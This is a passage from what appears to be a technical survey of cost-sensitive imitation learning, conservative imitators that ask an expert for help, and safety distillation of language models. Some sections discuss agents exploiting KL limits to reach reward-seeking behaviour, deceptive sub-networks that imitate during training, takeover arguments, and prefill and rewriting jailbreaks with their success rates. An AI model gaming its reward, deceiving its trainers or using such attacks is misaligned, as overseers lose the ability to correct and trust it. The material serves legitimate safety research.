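The simplest design adds a penalty to the imitation loss. *Goal-Based Vision-Language Driving* (2025) trains on the squared error in steering and speed, plus 0.1 times a penalty for jerky control and 0.05 times a collision penalty. The collision penalty applies when a one-second simulation of the chosen action ends in a crash. The small weights keep the penalties from overpowering imitation, so they aren't estimates of harm.

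One second is also much shorter than the period a cost-to-go covers. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in that time but needs about 55 metres to stop under firm braking. If there is no room to swerve, the penalty first appears when the crash is already unavoidable, and the earlier action that caused it is not penalised.

The shape of a penalty matters as well as its size. *DRIFT* (2026) adds a penalty for planned positions near the road edge because imitation loss alone left some of them slightly off narrow roads. On the road, the penalty rises as the edge gets closer, which pushes the plan away from it. Off the road, the penalty is a large constant. Whatever its size, a constant has no gradient, so it doesn't push the plan back, and the system relies on the imitation loss for that.

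Shang and colleagues put safety into the imitation target instead. Their model chooses among 8,192 candidate paths. A simulator gives each path a safety score between 0 and 1, which combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort. The target probability of a path is proportional to

(similarity to the human path)^0.1 × (safety score)^1.

With these exponents, a path that is ten times as similar to the human's gets only 1.26 times the probability, while a path with ten times the safety score gets ten times the probability. A path with a safety score of zero gets no probability, however closely it follows the human's.

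A second stage trains on pairs of paths. The preferred path has the highest combined score, and the rejected path is the one closest to the human's among those with a safety score below 0.3. These pairs target errors that squared distance misses, because the rejected path is similar to the human's but dangerous. All scores in the table are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Training signal | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the road | Progress | Overall |
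|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human similarity only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Safety score only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, then paired training | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

Training on the safety score alone gave a better overall score than imitation but was worse at avoiding collisions. It produced aggressive driving, and the gains in progress and road-keeping outweighed the collisions in the overall score. Training for similarity to human driving therefore added some caution that the scoring formula lacked. The overall scores also overstate the method's benefit, because the benchmark uses the same formula as the training.

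A fixed penalty weight that balances imitation against safety is hard to choose, and *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) avoids relying on one. The method assumes that a safety filter can compute, for each situation, the closest action that keeps the car within its limits. Training alternates one imitation step with several steps that pull the policy's actions towards these safe actions. In a simulated race, this reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 15% to 1% without slowing the laps. The best weighted penalty left about six times as many violations as this method.

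Their theory doesn't explain the result, though, because its conditions don't hold in the racing task. They attribute the gain to the data the policy collected during training. The method also takes more computation, and it requires knowing the safe actions in advance, which is much easier on a race track than in a city.

### Learning the cost from human takeovers

When nobody can specify the cost of an error, a supervisor's decision to take over is evidence of that cost. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), an earlier method called RLIF treats the start of each takeover as a negative reward, so the supervisor's corrections don't have to be close to optimal.

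But supervisors often react late. If a robot drifts off its path and the supervisor grabs the controls just before it hits a tree, the recorded correction shows how to avoid a tree but not how to stay on the path. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) therefore learn a cost for every action in the period before a takeover. They assume a supervisor steps in when the accumulated cost exceeds a tolerance, and they ask the supervisor roughly how high that tolerance was.

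This allows comparisons between stretches of driving. If a supervisor with high tolerance took over in one stretch, and one with the same or lower tolerance didn't take over in another, the first stretch must have had a higher cost. A model trained on many such pairs estimates the cost of each action. The policy then minimizes the squared estimated cost in all situations plus the squared distance from the supervisor's action where one exists. The cost term trains the policy to avoid the early drift, even though no one demonstrated how to correct it. Zhu and colleagues report fewer crashes without worse performance in simulated driving and humanoid control, but warn that setting the learned costs too high makes the policy overly conservative.

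### How much to trust simulated consequences

Some of the recent improvement in driving comes from training policies in situations they get into themselves, without any explicit penalty for collisions. *OPTED* (2026) trains driving models to match a teacher during their own simulated trips. One model's driving score rose from 26.5 to 41.8 and another's from 3.9 to 37.1, but the first model drove about as far between at-fault collisions as before. A higher driving score is therefore weak evidence that the most serious errors have become rarer.

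In *Lao Siji*, which adapted an open-source driver-assistance model, the largest gains came in turns, where the final policy left its route in 3 scenes and ended off the road in 6, compared with 21 and 14 for a version trained only on recorded driving. Removing a block of extra imitation examples also improved the overall score slightly. When the policy reaches a position the human never visited, the log records a different place, moment and traffic.

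The simulator had a similar weakness. Its other cars replay recorded movements and don't react, so a car that stops correctly at a light and then sets off a little late is hit from behind. On a real road, the driver behind would usually wait. A collision penalty computed in that simulator would train a policy to avoid hesitating, and a larger cost ratio would strengthen that effect.

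## Imitating only where the plausible models of the expert agree

Penalizing harmful outcomes requires a simulator, sensor or supervisor that can identify them. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that doesn't need a list of harms. It keeps several models of the expert that fit the demonstrations so far, acts only to the extent that they agree, and otherwise lets the expert decide. The imitator may ask the expert unnecessary questions, but that error is less serious than doing something the expert would never have done.

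Suppose two models of the expert driver are still plausible in the braking example.

| | Brake | Slow down | Accelerate | Ask the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |
| Equal average of A and B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Conservative imitator | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |

The conservative imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These minima add up to 0.80, so it queries the expert the other 20% of the time. An imitator that averaged the two models would accelerate 5% of the time, even if model A is right and the expert never accelerates here.

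If the harms are 0, 1 and 1,000, as before, and model A is correct, the averaging imitator has an expected harm of 50.15. The conservative imitator has an expected harm of 0.12, including the cases where the expert takes over, compared with 0.10 for the expert alone.

### Choosing the plausible models

Each candidate model starts with a prior weight. Whenever the expert acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It ignores its own actions because they contain no new information about the expert. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.

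Suppose α is 0.01, A and B start with equal weights, A is correct, and the same situation keeps recurring. Each answer favours A by a factor of about 1.17 on average, so B drops out after roughly 30 answers. At one question every five steps, that takes about 150 steps. After that, the imitator copies A without asking.

A smaller α keeps more models, which makes the imitator safer but more dependent on the expert. If the imitator also kept a poor model that gave braking 0.10 and slowing down 0.90, the minimum probabilities would fall to 0.10, 0.10 and 0, and it would ask the expert 80% of the time. It would ask just as often if the models disagreed by the same amount about two harmless actions. α therefore sets a general level of caution, and a developer who knows which disagreements are dangerous cannot use that knowledge here.

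### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees rest on these assumptions:

- The expert's true policy is one of the candidate models, and α is smaller than its prior weight w.
- The expert always answers.
- For the result on unlikely events, the world and the expert react to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

The environment can be almost anything, and it never has to restart. DAgger, by contrast, needs repeated trips.

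Under these assumptions, the true model stays plausible forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

s = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³.

This is finite, so questions must become rare, although they may never stop completely.

The theorem on unlikely events concerns anything that could happen within t steps. Let p be the event's probability if the expert did all the acting, and let X = t²s/(27p). The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays plausible is at most

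t²s / (ln X − 3 ln ln(1 + X^(1/3)))³.

This bound shrinks towards zero as p does, so an event that was unlikely enough under the expert is also unlikely under the imitator.

While the true model of the expert is plausible, the lowest probability that any plausible model gives an action can't exceed the expert's own. If the imitator asks the expert to take over with probability θ, the action's total probability is at most (1 + θ) times the expert's. An action that the expert would never take therefore keeps a probability of zero. Over 20 steps, an event can become at most 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times as likely as under the expert if the imitator asks 20% of the time, but only about 1.2 times as likely if it asks 1% of the time.

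The theorems' numerical bounds are too loose to be useful in practice. With three actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.01, s is 180 million, which would allow the imitator to ask 20% of the time for 22 billion steps. Over 100 steps, the bound on an event's probability falls below 1 only if the expert's probability is below about 10^−5,000. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α³ unfortunate and don't know whether a better bound exists.

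Their simulation went much better than the bounds suggest. The imitator learned to recommend restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the expert an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. That is about 1.5% of steps, but most steps needed no recommendation, so it referred a larger share of the real decisions to the expert. The simulation was also built so that the true model was among the candidates, which no developer could count on with a human expert.

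### Staying close to an averaged imitator

Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results, while limiting how far it may move from an imitator. They usually measure this with reverse KL, with the imitator in the teacher's place. If the imitator were a perfect copy of a trusted expert, taking any action the expert never takes would make the divergence infinite, so any finite limit would rule it out. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this protection fails when the imitator is an average over plausible models.

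In the table, the average gives accelerating a probability of 0.05. An agent that always accelerates there is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0, away from the average, but infinitely far from model A. If accelerating earns enough reward and the limit is slightly above 3, training will produce this agent.

More demonstrations don't remove the problem. For any model of the expert, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and then chooses whatever earns the most reward. No past data can distinguish the two. In the paper's theory, each extra bit in a model's program halves the model's prior weight. If the event and the switch take 20 extra bits to describe, the average gives the switch a weight of about one in a million. The agent can wait for the event, use up about 14 nats of its divergence limit once, and maximise reward from then on. Extra data helps only by making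 simple, unprecedented events harder to find, and the paper proves that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

The paper also tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral was capped at either 10 or 20 over a conversation of 256 tokens. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then often said nothing too, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Much of the divergence came in the first few replies, and staying silent after that added little.

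A divergence of 10 corresponds to odds of roughly 1 in 22,000, and the paper argues that real teachers fall silent like this less often than that. GPT-3.5, as judge, rated the original model's teaching above the agent's in 85% of comparisons at the lower limit and 89% at the higher one. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch an imitator to simple, unhuman behaviour with a small, one-off increase in divergence. It does not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is itself simple, and it includes only six trained agents, after a seventh was excluded for earning too little reward.

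The proposed fix is to measure an agent's divergence from the conservative imitator's minima. If the true model of the expert is among the plausible ones, each minimum is no larger than the expert's probability, so the agent's divergence from the minima is at least as large as its divergence from the expert. Any agent within the limit is therefore also within that limit of the real expert. An agent that always brakes has a divergence of 0.36 from the minima and 0.11 from model A, while one that always accelerates has infinite divergence from both.

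Sometimes the minima are so low that no agent can stay within the limit, so the agent must be allowed to ask instead of acting. The paper does not test the repair experimentally, because nobody had a practical way to compute it for a large language model. Training several networks and taking their minima might approximate it, but the authors hesitate to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. The repair also limits how far an agent can improve on the expert, because it rules out any action that no expert would consider, even a brilliant one.

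### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

An agent can also decide when to ask by checking how closely the current situation resembles earlier ones. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this for irreversible errors. The agent can't learn about them by trial and error, and it never observes the probability of a catastrophe. Its only information comes from a mentor who, when asked, shows what they would do.

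They first prove that asking the mentor isn't enough by itself. Suppose a line is divided into many short sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer in one section gives no information about the next. An agent that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions will never ask in most sections, so it has to guess there. In the worst case, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

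Success becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough for ordinary online learning, and if an action that the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Their algorithm then works like this:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that action.
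3. If the two situations are similar enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
4. The agent also asks at random from time to time, to keep the learning algorithm accurate.

The learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how much each mistake can add to the risk of catastrophe. As the number of steps grows, the total extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks a question.

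*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor. Ignoring constants, the number of questions the agent asks over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Over a million steps, the agent would ask on 3% of steps with one feature, 10% with two and 53% with ten. A camera image has far more than ten features. The paper suggests that starting from recorded demonstrations could reduce the number of questions considerably.

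This method doesn't need to run many models of the mentor to detect disagreement, but it relies on a perfect measure of similarity. If the measure rates a road with a cyclist half hidden behind a van as similar to an empty road, the agent will drive on without asking. The conservative imitator could make the same error if none of its plausible models detects the cyclist.

### Whether ordinary imitation is already safe enough

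These safeguards may be unnecessary for preventing human extinction. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that a very capable imitator of humans would probably not cause it. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be easy to distinguish from a human, whereas an advanced imitator should be hard to distinguish from one.

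They then reply to six arguments that imitation could still end in disaster:

- **Choosing what to think about.** An accurate predictor may need a part that directs its attention, and that part might seize resources to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would only need to represent effects inside the computation, because it would never have observed its choices affecting anything else.
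- **Invented senders.** A predictor might take seriously the idea that intelligent beings are sending it the data and will slip in a harmful "mistake" later. They reply that the same data always has a simpler explanation without the beings.
- **Optimal planning.** "Achieve the goal as well as possible" may be a simpler description than "achieve it as a human would". They reply that human behaviour looks nothing like optimal planning, so the data would rule this out.
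- **Stories about AI.** An imitator might continue a story in which an AI takes over the world. They reply that a human author can't write a plan that would really work, so neither would an imitator of that author.
- **Planning inside the imitator.** To imitate human planning, an imitator must contain something that can plan. They reply that computing a plan doesn't carry it out.
- **Deception during training.** A network might contain a part with its own goal that imitates well during training and pursues the goal afterwards. They reply that during training this part would only ever approve the network's imitation of humans, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler.

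Cohen and Hutter concede that their reply on deception is not conclusive, partly because it depends on the design of the network. The conservative imitator offers some protection because, as long as one honest model remains plausible, a deceptive model can't make the imitator take an action that the honest model rules out. It can only make the imitator ask the expert a question.

The main argument also has a gap. No human has ever had the chance to control everyone else, so there is no data on what people would do with that chance. An imitator with abilities or opportunities that no human has had would be in a situation its demonstrations don't cover. This weakens the claim about taking power more than the claim about extinction, since many people have wanted to rule others and hardly any have wanted everyone dead.

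The argument also covers only systems trained purely to imitate. Cohen and Hutter think agents that plan over the long term to maximise reward are much more dangerous, and developers usually train language models by reinforcement learning after the imitation stage. The Mixtral experiment shows how reward can bring out behaviour that an imitator would rarely produce.

Most harmful errors are also far less extreme than extinction. Even a faithful imitator of human drivers would have accidents as humans do, and a less faithful one could have many more without looking obviously unlike a human. The argument is therefore little reason for a developer worried about collisions to leave out other safeguards.

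### The cost of many models and many questions

Running a thousand plausible models takes about a thousand times as much computation as running one. When Cohen posted the result online as *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that efficient learning methods usually run a single hypothesis. Christiano also thought the simplest honest model might take 100 bits more to describe than the simplest deceptive one. There could then be about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, deceptive models with more prior weight than the honest one, and each could force a question at a different time. Cohen expected honest models to be simpler, and worked on the safeguard in case this was wrong.

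A larger α saves computation but can remove the protection. Another commenter, Koen Holtman, considered 10 billion models with equal weights. With α = 0.0001, the imitator keeps only 10,000 of them, so the chance that it keeps the true model is one in a million. Keeping them all would require an α of 10^−10 or less.

A developer could run five separately trained networks instead, but networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes, as Evan Hubinger pointed out in the same discussion. If each network misses a hazard 10% of the time, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when their errors coincide completely, in which case the extra networks add no safety. Cohen agreed that the theorem solves the problem only for idealized reasoning over all the candidate models.

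The expert's time is also limited. A car that makes ten decisions a second and asks the expert about 1% of them would ask every ten seconds on average, often leaving the expert too little time to answer. Cohen and colleagues describe earlier work that groups the questions. The imitator starts asking when its estimated error rises above one threshold and continues until the estimate falls below a lower one. This requires more answers in total but interrupts the expert less often.

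When no one can answer, the imitator still has to act. It could rescale the minima to add up to 1, which in the first example gives 0.875 for braking, 0.125 for slowing down and 0 for accelerating. Accelerating remains excluded, but slowing down is now more likely than under model A, so the guarantee no longer holds. With the poor third model included, rescaling gives braking and slowing down 0.5 each, although models A and B both strongly favour braking. Rescaling is impossible if every action has a minimum of zero.

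The other option is a fixed fallback, such as a language model declining to answer. A moving car has no equally harmless fallback. Stopping is usually safe in a car park but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway, so choosing a fallback requires the estimates of harm that the conservative imitator otherwise doesn't need.

Christiano also worried that many cautious systems might stop at once. Suppose each of 10,000 cars needs 30 seconds of help once an hour. If the requests are spread evenly, about 83 operators are busy at any time. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and every car asks for help within the same minute, the company needs about 5,000 operators, and without them most of the cars will use the fallback at the same time. A developer should test the fallback with the whole fleet using it, because thousands of stopped cars could block ambulances across the city, even if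 one stopped car would only be a nuisance.

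## Writing unequal costs into distillation from a teacher model

A teacher model can give a probability for every output, but neither direction of KL divergence includes information about which outputs are dangerous, so the developer has to add it.

### Which errors each KL direction penalizes

Suppose a teacher assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 to four possible answers, and only the last answer is harmful. The table shows how four students score against this teacher.

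| Student | Probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the harmless rare answer too often | 0.50, 0.39, 0.10, 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.149 | 1% |
| Gives the harmful answer too often | 0.50, 0.39, 0.01, 0.10 | 0.077 | 0.149 | 10% |
| Almost never gives the second answer | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.527 | 0.604 | 1% |
| Never gives the harmful answer | 0.51, 0.48, 0.01, 0 | infinite | 0.010 | 0% |

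The first two students each move 0.09 from the second answer to a rare one. The calculation is the same for both:

- forward KL = 0.48 ln(0.48/0.39) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.10) = 0.100 − 0.023 = 0.077
- reverse KL = 0.39 ln(0.39/0.48) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.01) = −0.081 + 0.230 = 0.149

The second student gives ten times as many harmful answers as the first, but as in the braking example, neither score would change if the rare answer were harmless.

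The third student almost never gives the teacher's second answer. Forward KL penalizes this heavily because the teacher gives that answer 48% of the time. The reverse KL penalty is less than half as large because the student so rarely gives the answer. If the second answer is a refusal, this student has lost nearly all of the teacher's tendency to refuse.

The last student is the safest of the four, but its forward KL is infinite because it gives the harmful answer zero probability. Real networks never give an output a probability of exactly zero, but forward KL still pulls the harmful answer's probability up towards the teacher's 1%. Reverse KL hardly penalizes this student, but an exact copy of the teacher also minimizes reverse KL, so with either direction a student becomes safer than its teacher only by accident.

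*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) shows that reverse KL works like reinforcement learning in which an output a receives a reward of log q(a) − log p(a), where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. The first student's harmless rare answer and the second student's harmful answer receive the same reward, ln(0.01/0.10), or about −2.3.

### Adding costs to the objective

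The simplest repair is to subtract a cost from that reward. The objective to minimize is then

Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)] + λ Σ p(a) c(a),

where c(a) is the harm from output a, and λ sets how far the student may move from the teacher to avoid one unit of harm. A student that can represent any distribution does best with

p(a) proportional to q(a) × e^(−λc(a)).

If the harmful answer has a cost of 1 and the others have a cost of 0, λ = 4.6 makes the harmful answer about 100 times less likely relative to the others. If its probability was 1%, it falls to about 0.01%, and the other answers stay in the same proportions to one another.

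This objective needs an estimate of harm for everything the student might produce. The harm from a language model usually depends on the whole answer, so in practice a classifier or a reviewer has to score finished answers. The student then learns to avoid only the harms that the scorer recognizes.

Weights inside forward KL are easier to get wrong. Leaving out terms the student can't change, the weighted objective is

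−Σ w(a) q(a) log p(a),

and its minimum has p(a) proportional to w(a) × q(a). A developer who gives the harmful answer a weight of 100 because it is a costly error raises its probability from 1% to about 50%. Extra weight on harmful cases makes sense for an alarm, which should predict harm more readily. A language model that gives more probability to a harmful answer produces it more often. The weight on a harmful output therefore has to be below 1, and a weight of 0.01 has the same effect here as λ = 4.6.

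Weights can also go on positions in the text instead of on outputs:

Σ w(t) × (divergence between teacher and student at position t).

Jin and colleagues propose a related loss. It uses reverse KL everywhere and adds forward KL only at positions where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8, since several continuations may be reasonable there. A safety version would need a way to identify the positions where a mistake is harmful. Position weights don't change the target, because the best student still copies the teacher at every position. They only affect where a student with limited capacity is most accurate, so they can't remove a harmful answer that the teacher gives.

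A developer can also set a limit on harm instead of a price. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Adaptive Weighting in Knowledge Distillation*, write this as

minimize the distillation loss, subject to average safety ≥ a chosen minimum.

They turn the safety limit into part of a single objective, the distillation loss minus μ times average safety. A larger μ makes the student safer but less faithful to the teacher. As with the limits on catastrophe discussed earlier, the limit corresponds to a particular weight. In the example, capping the probability of the harmful answer at 0.1% under reverse KL gives the same student as a cost with λ = 2.3.

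Flouro and Chadwick's constraint requires a list of safety-critical tokens, such as medical terms, and a measure of how reliably the student predicts them. It has two weaknesses as a safeguard:

- Safety counts as perfect wherever the correct token isn't on the list, even if the student gives a high probability to a dangerous token there.
- If 2% of correct tokens are on the list, average safety can't fall below 0.98, so a minimum of 0.95 rules nothing out.

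A developer could avoid both by limiting the rate of harmful outputs directly and measuring it only on prompts where harm is possible. The rest of the paper's framework concerns how to weight several teachers, not several kinds of error. It also requires every teacher to have a minimum weight. If that minimum is 0.2, a teacher that gives a harmful output 10% of the time contributes at least 2% probability to that output in the combined target, whereas the conservative imitator would use the lowest probability any plausible model gave. The paper supports these ideas with proof sketches, not experiments.

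### A different target for harmful prompts

Labelling a prompt as harmful or harmless is much easier than pricing every answer to it. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, give the student a different teacher target for each kind of prompt. The "safety tax" in the title is the loss of reasoning ability that often follows safety training. Their method, OPSA, works like this:

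1. The student writes an answer to a training prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model serves as the teacher. It gets the same prompt and the student's answer so far, plus an instruction that the student never gets.
3. On a harmful prompt, the instruction is to refuse briefly. On a harmless one, it is to answer directly without refusing or adding disclaimers.
4. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

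Writing D for the divergence summed over all tokens of the student's answer, the objective is

Σ over harmful prompts D(teacher instructed to refuse, student) + Σ over harmless prompts D(teacher instructed to help, student).

D is forward KL in the paper's formula and an equal mix of forward and reverse KL in its main experiments. Both sums have the same weight, but the number of prompts of each kind also acts as a weight. A developer could multiply the first sum by a cost ratio.

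The method needs a label for each prompt and an instruction that reliably produces refusals. To choose the instruction, Fu and colleagues measured how often each of 30 candidates changed the untrained model's answer from unsafe to safe. They then trained three models with each of three candidates, whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, a more effective instruction led to fewer harmful answers after training.

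They report no corresponding increase in over-refusal (refusals of harmless requests), but their detailed results show one. For the smallest model, the refusal rate on one set of harmless prompts rose from 0.3% with the weakest instruction to 23.5% with the strongest, with wide variation between runs. The other two models also refused more harmless prompts. An effective refusal instruction therefore increases over-refusal, even when harmless prompts have their own target.

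The main experiments compare OPSA with two earlier methods. SafeChain trains on safe answers from a much larger model. ThinkSafe instructs the model to write its own refusals, filters them with the safety classifier Llama Guard, and trains the model on the resulting fixed set of texts with log loss. Each cell below gives the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that were harmful, then the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused.

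| Model | Before training | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 1.7 | 46.7 / 2.5 | 19.0 / 14.8 | 15.4 / 6.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 0.2 | 40.5 / 1.3 | 13.8 / 4.6 | 3.9 / 11.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 0.8 | 34.0 / 0.8 | 1.1 / 8.1 | 1.9 / 6.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 / 0.7 | 51.1 / 2.6 | 42.0 / 13.9 | 32.3 / 6.3 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 / 0.3 | 34.4 / 1.1 | 10.0 / 8.0 | 8.8 / 4.1 |

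OPSA led to fewer harmful responses than ThinkSafe in four of the five models, and to fewer refusals of harmless prompts in four. Its average score on mathematics, science and coding tests was higher in all five, by 3.0 points on average, but in three of them it was still below the model's score before safety training.

Fu and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on the student's own answers. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because OPSA also uses the teacher's full probabilities and adds the instruction to help on harmless prompts. ThinkSafe has no such instruction, which could explain much of its over-refusal. Llama Guard also labeled which responses were harmful, so the table doesn't count any harm it failed to detect.

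Results against deliberate attacks were mixed. When an attacker forced the first words of a harmful answer, OPSA resisted better than ThinkSafe in every model, and no such attack succeeded against two of the OPSA-trained Qwen models. When another AI model kept rewriting failed requests, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe in three of the five models. Average success rates also understate how exposed a model is. Human-written attacks on the OPSA-trained Qwen3-8B succeeded 0.7% of the time, but at least one attack worked for 62% of the 159 harmful requests. The second figure is the better guide if a single success is enough to cause harm.

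*LEAF-OPD* (Pang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar split to make models forget chosen facts. The teacher is instructed to withhold those facts on questions about them, and gets no instruction on other questions. Without the part of the objective that covers the other questions, training targeted only the costly error, and a score for general usefulness fell from 0.642 to 0.017 in Qwen3-8B, though only from 0.689 to 0.658 in Llama2-7B.

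### Corrections in the first few tokens

Fu and colleagues also measured where in an answer the safety correction is concentrated. They took 500 answers that Qwen3-0.6B had written to harmful prompts and compared the model's probabilities at each token with and without the refusal instruction. The gap was largest within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was also large at words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here", and at formatting marks for titles and bold text.

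ThinkSafe's log loss weights every answer token equally. A model trained with ThinkSafe still differed from the instructed teacher throughout the answer, including at the start, and OPSA reduced this difference more. This fits the view that a model's first words largely determine whether it complies.

The teacher's correction can fade after the first tokens even when the later text is harmful. If the student has already written "Sure, here are the steps", that opening becomes part of the teacher's input, and the teacher may continue it. The fading therefore doesn't show that the first tokens deserve most of the weight.

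Pang and colleagues found such teachers. Given the privacy instruction, a weak teacher could write a proper refusal on its own, but when it scored an answer that revealed the facts, it penalized the first token heavily and the rest hardly at all. They trained some students on the first token alone, some on whole answers, and some with a teacher that had a little extra training on refusals. The table shows how closely the students' answers still matched the ones they should have forgotten, where 1 is a perfect match.

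| Training | Llama2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.985 | 0.933 |
| Weak teacher, first token only, forward KL | 0.449 | 0.288 |
| Weak teacher, first token only, reverse KL | 0.917 | 0.270 |
| Weak teacher, whole answer, forward KL | 0.039 | 0.003 |
| Weak teacher, whole answer, reverse KL | 0.736 | 0.554 |
| Strengthened teacher, whole answer, either direction | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The direction of the KL divergence hardly mattered with the strengthened teacher, but forward KL did far better with the weak one. A calculation suggests that this is because forward KL gives a much larger gradient when the student rarely refuses. Suppose the instructed teacher refuses with probability 0.99 and the student with probability 0.001. The gradient of forward KL with respect to the student's raw score for refusing has magnitude 0.989, the difference between the two probabilities. For reverse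 KL the magnitude is only 0.011, because the gradient is proportional to the student's probability of refusing. If the teacher's correction lasts for only a few tokens, reverse KL may change the student too little to establish the refusal.

Reverse KL gives the stronger gradient when the student produces something the teacher avoids. For the earlier student that gives the harmful answer 10% of the time, the gradient on that answer is 0.22 under reverse KL and 0.09 under forward KL. So forward KL is better for teaching a safe response that the student almost never gives, and reverse KL is better for suppressing a harmful one that it gives too often. Neither gradient would change if the rare answer were harmless.

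### Forward KL, reverse KL and the price of a refusal

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with each direction separately and with the equal mix, keeping everything else the same.

| Divergence | Harmful responses | Harmless prompts refused | Composite safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 11.83% | 10.25% | 88.80 |
| Reverse KL | 13.55% | 8.49% | 88.48 |
| Equal mix | 15.42% | 6.41% | 88.18 |

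The best choice depends on the relative cost of the two errors. If the harm rate counts k times as much as the refusal rate, forward KL beats the mix when

11.83k + 10.25 < 15.42k + 6.41,

which means k > 3.84/3.59, or about 1.07. Below that, the mix is best. Reverse KL is never the best of the three.

This choice is hidden in the composite score, which is 100 minus the average of five error rates. Three of the rates measure harm and two measure over-refusal, so k is 1.5 only because of the number of tests of each kind. A third refusal test that left the average over-refusal rate unchanged would have reduced k to 1 and moved the mix to first place. Fu and colleagues recognize the imbalance and choose the mix anyway, because they weight both rates equally and consider false refusals the failure that users notice most. That is a judgment about costs, and the developer of a system that can give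 instructions for weapons might reasonably judge differently. Fu and colleagues also used the composite score to choose which checkpoint of each model to report, so the same ratio influenced the reported figures.

A threshold of 1.07 applies to the two error rates, and it applies to individual errors only when harmful and harmless requests are equally common. If 1% of real requests are harmful, the system gets 99 harmless requests for every harmful one, so a harmful response has to be about 106 times as bad as a false refusal before forward KL has the lower total cost.

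The test is also too small to show that the KL direction caused these differences. Each divergence had one training run, and the mix gave more harmful responses than either of its components. If the direction were the main influence, the mix would probably have fallen between them. The differences could be largely chance, so a developer should repeat the comparison with several random seeds before choosing a divergence for its safety.

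### How the direction affects diversity

There is firmer evidence for the effect of KL direction on how varied the student's outputs are. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* proves that when training with forward KL has converged,

student's average entropy = teacher's average entropy + remaining forward KL.

This holds for models with the usual final layer, including most language models. The same paper concludes that when such a student can't match the teacher, it spreads its probability too widely rather than becoming overconfident. Reverse KL usually lowers entropy, unless the teacher is very hard for the student to copy. When student and teacher are already close, the two directions of KL have almost the same gradient, so the choice between them hardly matters.

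A student can learn from the teacher's text or its own with either KL direction. In the paper's experiments on mathematics problems, the direction affected entropy two to three times as much as the source of the text. OPSA's objective, as written, combines the student's own text with forward KL, a combination that Zhao and colleagues identify with DAgger.

Zhao and colleagues also tested all four combinations on mathematics. Reverse KL raised average accuracy by 2.5 points, but it did not reliably raise the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. Jin and colleagues found a similar loss of variety. Their teacher was highly uncertain at 18.5% of tokens, while a student trained with reverse KL was highly uncertain at only 6.8%.

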